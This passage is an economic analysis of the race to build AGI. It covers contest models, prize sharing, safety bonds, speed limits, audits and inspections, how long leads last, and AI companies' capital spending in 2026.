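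A player may also deploy early because it thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each player believes that its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. In the example, letting the rival go first then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 20. Deploying itself subtracts only 10 from a player's payoff, so each player would want to go first even if they split the prize equally. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the loss from a catastrophe. Sharing the prize can't remove it, because the player wants to prevent a catastrophe caused by its rival's system.

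Tan recommends erring toward a larger share because nobody knows the true risk, but too large a share discourages useful work. With an equal split, the follower always does better than the leader by the cost of deployment. If safe AGI were worth 200 in the example, the leader would expect 30 and the follower 40. Each would therefore wait for the other to pay for deployment, even though both would want AGI to exist.

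It also matters whether the loser has to compete to receive its share. In 2019, economists modelled the AGI race as an all-pay contest in which teams maximise their chance of winning as long as they don't expect to lose money. Only the most competitive team then enters, unless several are exactly equal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two teams' chances of success are

0.4 × x/(10 + X) and 0.3 × x/(10 + X)

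where x is a team's own outlay and X is the total. The stronger team spends 30, at which point it just breaks even. The weaker team could break even only if the total were 20 or less, so it stays out. If the stronger team maximised profit instead, it would hold back, and both would enter, spending 7.5 and 12.5.

In the same example, an intermediate prize of 20 for a useful but less powerful system raises the stronger team's outlay from 30 to 40 and its chance of reaching AGI from 30 to 32 per cent, if a team's chance of building that system instead is 0.5 × x/(10 + X). An intermediate prize therefore speeds up the race if teams have to work for it, whereas Tan's follower receives its share without doing anything. A tax on the winner slows the race. Without the intermediate prize, a 50 per cent tax on the main prize lowers the stronger team's outlay to 10, and a 75 per cent tax keeps every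 team out. The 2019 paper proposed taxing unsafe AGI more heavily than safe AGI, which requires a government that can tell them apart and collect the tax.

### A bond that the first to deploy can lose

A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out, unlike the shared cost of a catastrophe. Tan proposes that a developer deposit money with an independent party before deployment and forfeit the deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost of a catastrophe to one player, or 400 in the first example.

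That figure assumes the developer loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description of the scheme implies, a deposit of 80 would be enough in the example. Making the deposit depend on certification is also more practical, since nobody could collect a debt after an extinction.

Tan concedes that even 2D for a global catastrophe is more than any company or state could pay, and that a leader might willingly forfeit its deposit for dominance. He expects smaller deposits to help somewhat, and to work best against disasters that people survive. A state that answers to no regulator could refuse to pay a deposit.

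### A common limit on speed

A speed limit restricts what contestants may do to win the prize, without changing the prize. Gan estimates its effect for three labs during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

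The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describe a scenario rather than a forecast. Gan chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, as in that scenario. The common rule cuts that share to 0.06 per cent. Labs in the model can still finish on so little because their compute is assumed to keep doubling every six months, which multiplies it almost 3,000-fold in 69 months.

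The table compares several changes to the contest in the same scenario.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Two labs race instead of three | 53% |
| A month's lead counts half as much | 49% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
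| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

Making a lead count for less corresponds to lowering the decisiveness of a Tullock contest. A smaller prize has the same effect, because decisiveness and the prize affect a lab's choice only through their product. In the baseline, a losing lab that survives keeps a quarter of what the winner has. If it kept half, the chance of catastrophe would also fall to 49 per cent.

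A month of delay gives safety research more time and so lowers the hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. But a lab that waits alone loses 0.25 per cent by receiving its payoff a month later and 2.5 per cent by falling behind its rivals, a total of 2.75 per cent. Because it counts only a third of the hazard that its research adds, it will wait only if the delay lowers that hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 per cent, which is why the labs race. Under a common rule, nobody falls behind and the labs count the whole hazard, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough.

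The next table shows this hurdle and the resulting chance of catastrophe for each combination.

| | Each lab counts a third of its hazard | Each lab counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead helps to win the prize | 8.25% hurdle, 75% risk | 2.75% hurdle, 33% risk |
| A lead makes no difference | 0.75% hurdle, 12% risk | 0.25% hurdle, 6% risk |

The share of the risk due to the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counted all of its hazard, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest would then close only 39 per cent of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, so each adds much less risk alone. Neither order is more correct, and the average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

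The contest's share of the gap also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when removed first and 20 per cent when removed second, an average of 44. Gan also points out that the contest contributes so much to the hurdle mostly because of his method, which sets the contest's strength to whatever is needed to explain the assumed speed. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that speed as an equilibrium.

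One lab's restraint achieves little because the other two remain dangerous. If the other two didn't react, the risk would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. In Gan's calculation they slow down somewhat, cutting their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last either, since each could gain by speeding up again.

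A rule for one country's labs is hard to sustain if a foreign lab is close behind. Suppose two labs obey the common rule and a third, perhaps in another country, keeps racing at its old speed. On Gan's formulas, the risk is then about 39 per cent and the outsider wins the prize about 96 per cent of the time. The two labs that obey make everyone safer but almost certainly lose. Gan's model does not include foreign labs.

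The rule would also delay benefits to people outside the industry. Gan counts what the labs stand to gain at the end of the takeoff period, and by that measure the common rule more than triples their joint payoff. He does not count patients who would wait four more years for a cure, or people outside the labs who would die in a catastrophe. Counting both groups could justify a shorter or a longer delay. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow their research may look like a cartel. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim to show that an exemption would be harmless.

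### Publishing every finding

If Gan's three labs immediately published all their capability findings, they would slow down as much as they do under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit. All three would work from the same findings, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each lab would face the same choice between speed and safety as the industry as a whole.

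This is surprising, because published findings normally help others advance faster. In the model they do help, but they also take away the reward for making discoveries. That is a drawback where research is useful and safe, since a firm has less reason to pay for a discovery it can't keep to itself.

Actual releases fall short of full publication. A lab that publishes a year late keeps a year's lead, which in the model multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Labs can also keep their best work private, and whatever they publish reaches foreign rivals who may publish nothing. Gan treats full publication as a benchmark and does not claim that labs would keep to it without enforcement.

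### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Each company is to put internal controls on its models, create a team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and form an independent board committee to oversee the results.

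The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Being early still wins the prize, and each lab still takes into account only a third of the hazard it adds. The accord also has no penalties. It mentions that governments might later write the four layers into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let the labs choose their speed.

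Audits can make development safer at a given speed, but racing labs offset part of the gain by speeding up. If audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 per cent once the labs sped up. If every lab instead had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. The risk would then be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed.

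Gan's model doesn't include the audits, so it can't show whether they would catch a dangerous system before release. An auditor with the power to stop a deployment could do more than the model allows. Auditors could also become the inspectors that a later speed limit would need. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Gan's results fit Amodei's description better.

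### Seeing and trusting rivals

Better information about rivals can slow a race without changing the prize or anyone's permitted speed. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the more advanced firm always stops between two limits.

The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. Neither firm has a reason to go further, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never begun. The last firm still advancing will go at least that far, because in this model a rival's progress never makes a firm's own further progress less attractive.

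Even perfect observation can leave a large loss, because firms still gain from being ahead. In the earlier example, the market grows by 10 per cent per unit of progress, but firms competing for customers accept a hazard of up to 60 per cent. Suppose the hazard starts at 10 per cent per unit and grows exponentially, reaching 60 per cent after 4.5 units. The firms then stop somewhere between 2.0 and 4.5 units, with a total chance of disaster of 26 to 71 per cent. Two firms acting as one would stop at the start, because the hazard there already equals the growth of the market.

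The limits also depend on whether stopping is permanent and whether it ends the danger. If a firm can start again later, the upper limit no longer holds, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could support either earlier stopping or a longer race. If the danger persists after both firms stop, only a growing hazard gives them a reason to stop, because they will face a constant hazard anyway, however high it is. Firms that already face a high risk also have less future profit to protect.

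Observation helps less when it is delayed, because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, with time measured in years, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 per cent a year. The discount rate is 10 per cent, and disaster strikes on average after one year of racing. With instant observation, both firms stop at once. If firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If they notice fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the expected overshoot of the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion with the delay.

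Fifteen years is so long that slow detection alone seems a minor problem in this example. Doubt about the rival matters more. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational instead. With the numbers above and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give three zones:

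| Trust in the rival | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may all stop at once or all race, depending on what each expects |
| Above 17% | They can stop at once, and they rarely race for ever |

In the middle zone, a firm is willing to stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but not to stop first in the hope that the rival follows. In the top zone, stopping first can be worthwhile. When trust is 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

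The required trust is this low only because racing is so dangerous in the example. If disaster struck after an average of 20 months of racing instead of 12, the lowest zone would extend to 38 per cent and the middle zone would disappear. Trust also has to be justified. If each firm really has a 50 per cent chance of never stopping, at least one will race on in three cases out of four, and disaster will follow even if the other was willing to stop.

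A modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement to stop between firms that barely trust each other, although a larger improvement can make stopping worthwhile again. A firm that has agreed to stop may keep going until it has confirmed that its rival stopped, and faster detection makes this more attractive. But if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. In the example, with trust at about 8 per cent, both firms can agree to stop at once if the average detection delay is more than 2.3 years. If the delay is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, no equilibrium includes stopping. Below 7 months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first because the rival will respond so soon.

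Tan describes a different danger near the end of a race. Inspections let the leader take its time if they show that its rival is years away from AGI, but if they show that the leader is only weeks away, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system at once because it expects to lose everything otherwise. The firm that is behind in Fudenberg and Koh's model has less reason to panic because it still earns a profit. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, but inspectors can check a rival's chips and tests more easily than whether it will share after winning.

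## How closely the present AI race fits the model

Shared prizes, speed limits and inspections matter most if the race has a single prize that the winner can keep. The present race may not have one. Several AI companies earn money at the same time, none has a large lead, and people disagree about whether anyone will ever be able to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the companies' spending also produces something useful, unlike money spent on a failed application for a monopoly licence.

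### Could a lead last?

RAND uses a model of two economic blocs to work out when a lead would last. Both blocs have AI that can do any human job, but the leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. The blocs can then differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. The follower narrows these gaps by copying the leader's methods and building its own data centres.

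Three feedback loops work against the follower. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so a lead in quality widens by itself. In the deployment loop, developers learn from wider use how to improve their AI, and better AI attracts more use. In the reinvestment loop, the leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use.

The deployment loop can keep a lead alive even when each gap would close if left alone. When hardware is plentiful, RAND's equations amount to

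yearly change in quality gap = β × use gap − a × quality gap

yearly change in use gap = ρ × quality gap − b × use gap

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps would shrink on their own, while β and ρ measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The lead grows if βρ is greater than ab. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, but the gaps grow by about 10 per cent a year if both are 0.3.

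RAND ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

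These shares depend on the values that RAND chose to sample, so they are not probabilities. Of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion. RAND sampled uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5 for the rate at which a quality gap feeds itself, so about five in eight of all runs included an intelligence explosion by assumption. It let β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that neither has an empirical precedent.

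The model is more informative about what a follower could do. RAND let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest version of this policy prevented it in 93 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Whether a lead becomes permanent therefore depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own development. The model leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI, and RAND does not claim that a much richer bloc could force others to obey it.

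That further step would require what Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claims behind the argument that the United States should race for one: that AI conferring such an advantage is possible, that the United States can build it soon enough, and that racing would still be its best option after China responded.

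Supporters expect the United States to get there soon because they think AI will take over AI research. Developers could then run many copies of a system that thinks faster than people, and each generation would build a more capable successor. A country that was slightly ahead when this began could soon be far ahead in science and weapons. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what would start this process, how far it would go or how long it would take.

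He also argues that great superiority is often not enough to impose one's will. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island have kept outsiders away with stone-age technology. The island is a weak example because outsiders have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but the United States limited the harm it was willing to do. A country with fewer scruples, or with AI that could disarm a rival without a war, might succeed.

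If no decisive advantage is available, the contestants will have spent resources on a prize that didn't exist, and the race could still leave both sides worse off. Mateusz describes a standoff like the Cold War, in which each side has more destructive weapons than before and neither can safely use them.

### How quickly followers catch up

Comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, is a convenient way to test how long a lead lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American one. Earlier open models had similar lags when they came out, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

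Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more for military power than most other skills. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

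The leading companies' models are also close in capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's best model close behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that open models can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They describe investors' fear that models will become interchangeable goods with thin profit margins. Leading such a market for three months is worth much less than a monopoly.

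This is good evidence against a winner-take-all market today, but weaker evidence about a future with automated research. RAND cites an estimate that software progress in AI is now equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. At that pace, a three-month lead is equivalent to having 1.4 times as much computing power. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would be equivalent to having 8 times as much, so followers could face a far stronger leader without falling further behind in time.

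The published lags may also be too short. They cover only released models, and Raschka notes that the leading labs may have had private models at the same level earlier. Followers also learn from released models, so a leader that kept its best system private would probably be harder to catch.

### Contestants respond to the prize they expect

Contestants have to commit their money before anyone knows whether the prize is decisive, so their outlays depend on what they believe. Suppose two equal, risk-neutral companies compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1 for a market worth 100. Both think there is a 10 per cent chance that winning will also bring a decisive advantage, which would make the prize worth 1,000. They value the prize at

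0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190

and together spend half of that, or 95. If the decisive advantage turns out not to exist, they have spent 95 per cent of a prize worth 100. Without the mistaken hope they would have spent 50 per cent.

Beliefs about a rival can also start a race. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. Advocates of racing often say that China will race whatever the United States does. Mateusz found no clear sign, as of early 2025, that China's leaders were seeking world domination through AI, and warned that an American crash programme might persuade them to try.

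### What the largest investors spend

Four companies account for much of the world's investment in AI infrastructure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts of capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips).

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
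| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this spending is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion with a fifth company included. Not all of it is for AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending.

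The companies have also promised to spend heavily in later years. Anthropic's November 2026 filing disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Google's parent company had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September. Adding these sums to the capital spending in the table would be misleading, because they cover several years and because a data centre can appear in both companies' figures when an AI company rents computing power from a cloud provider.

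### How much of the spending is waste

Economists who study patent races distinguish research that is worth its cost from research that firms do only to be first. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled firms that each pay for a research project and then wait for a discovery that could come at any time. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm that joins the race ignores how its entry lowers its rivals' chances, so firms invest too much and too many may enter.

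A simplified model with invented numbers shows how to isolate the waste. A discovery is worth 100 when made, and future value is discounted at 10 per cent a year. Each lab costs 10 to set up and makes the discovery at an average rate of 0.2 per year. With n labs, the discovery's expected value today is 100 × 0.2n/(0.2n + 0.1).

| Labs | Average wait | Value of the discovery today | Total cost | Net gain |
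|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 66.7 | 10 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 80.0 | 20 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 1 year | 90.9 | 50 | 40.9 |
| 9 | 7 months | 94.7 | 90 | 4.7 |

The net gain is largest with two labs. But nine will enter, because each expects 94.7/9 = 10.5 for a cost of 10, while a tenth would lose money. The seven extra labs cost 70 and bring the discovery forward by almost two years, which is worth 14.7. The remaining 55.3 is waste, so both the total outlay of 90 and the 70 spent on extra labs overstate the waste.

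In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied firms that do research to lower their own production costs. Because the firms duplicate one another's work, the industry can spend more on research than is best for society while each firm lowers its costs by less than is best.

The case for extra research is stronger when knowledge spreads. If the discovery in the example were worth ten times as much to society as to the winner, the best number of labs would be seven instead of two. AI companies pass on some of their gains. According to Nolan, Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and its customers kept that money. Open-weight models spread the benefits further.

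The dissipation rate also depends on how much the spending benefits people outside the contest. If two equal firms compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, each spends 25, so the dissipation rate is 50 per cent. If half of each firm's spending produces something of equal value for other people, such as published research, the firms have no reason to change what they spend. The total is still 50, but only 25 is wasted, so the dissipation rate falls to 25 per cent.

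If the firms capture the value of the useful half of their spending, the dissipation rate does not fall. A data centre built for the race might later earn back half its cost from paying customers. Each unit a firm spends then has a net cost of only half a unit, so each firm spends 50 instead of 25. Together they spend 100, recover 50 and waste 50, which is the same dissipation rate as before. Profitable side uses can therefore explain very high spending on AI, but they do not make the race less wasteful.

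Both kinds of benefit exist in AI, and nobody has measured the split. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion almost covered its operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so customers valued its products at nearly what the company spent. But society may not have needed all of that spending, because without Anthropic many of those customers would have bought a similar model from a rival and lost only the difference in value between the two.

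Hardware keeps much of its value after the race for a particular model ends. Google told investors that it spent about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. The cost of haste is easier to see in Anthropic's accounts. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on buying computing power at short notice, which costs much more than buying it under long contracts. But part of that premium is a transfer to the owners of scarce chips.

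The most plausible sources of real waste are duplicated training runs and equipment that companies scrap early to stay ahead. Their combined cost could be large, but treating all $720–740 billion as dissipation would be a serious mistake.

### Why contestants spend so little

Tullock noticed that lobbyists usually spend far less than the favours they seek seem to be worth, which economists now call the Tullock paradox. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder gave a well-known example in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). American defence firms and their employees gave about $13 million in campaign contributions for the 2000 elections, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defence procurement.

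Spending on AI is much larger, but it too is small compared with the value of a decisive advantage. Four equal, risk-neutral contestants with r = 1 together spend three quarters of the prize's value. If the four companies' capital spending of about $730 billion all went toward such a contest, the prize would be worth about $970 billion. Fitzgerald estimates that they have spent over $2 trillion on capital in their entire history, which would imply a prize of about $2.7 trillion. RAND puts the world's yearly output at $100 trillion, so a company that expected to dominate the world economy should value winning at far more than either implied prize.

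Measuring the prize correctly removes part of the paradox. Most of the $134 billion paid for labour and materials, and only profit above the normal level was a rent. Tullock also observed that governments often grant favours wastefully, so a measure may cost the public a lot but bring its beneficiaries little. AI companies likewise receive only part of the value they create. Competition passes much of it to customers, and a three-month lead ends before a company can earn much from it.

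Ansolabehere and his co-authors argue that campaign contributions buy little influence, and that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics. This explanation applies less well to AI, where money buys computing power, which improves models. Still, if followers can match a result cheaply a few months later, additional spending does little to secure a lasting lead. In a Tullock contest, this corresponds to a low value of the decisiveness parameter r.

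Firms that share a prize each spend little on it. This free riding explains competition between single companies poorly, because they keep whatever profits they win, but it fits competition for national advantage better. If an American company gave the United States a lasting lead over China, most of the benefit would go to people who don't own its shares, so the company has little reason to spend its own money on that part of the prize.

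Contestants cannot easily borrow against a decisive advantage. A company can promise investors a share of future profits because courts will enforce the promise, but no court could enforce a debt against a winner that dominated every government. Outside investors are therefore likely to lend against the ordinary commercial prize instead, which keeps contestants close to the limits of their own budgets. Those limits are already visible in the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), which Fitzgerald calculates fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion.

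The simplest explanation is that the people who approve the spending are not trying to win a decisive advantage. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's discussions of their third-quarter results. Amazon instead justified its plans by saying its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Spending $220 billion a year is not paradoxically low for a prize of that kind.

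These explanations are compatible, and the last two probably matter most for AI. Both could change quickly. A government that came to believe in a decisive advantage could pay for its pursuit with taxes, without having to promise investors a return. RAND's range for national investment in AI hardware goes up to 10 per cent of output a year, a level RAND compares to wartime mobilisation. The four companies' spending is about 0.7 per cent of world output. Even when contestants spend little, they can compete by giving up safety, which doesn't appear in any forecast of capital spending.
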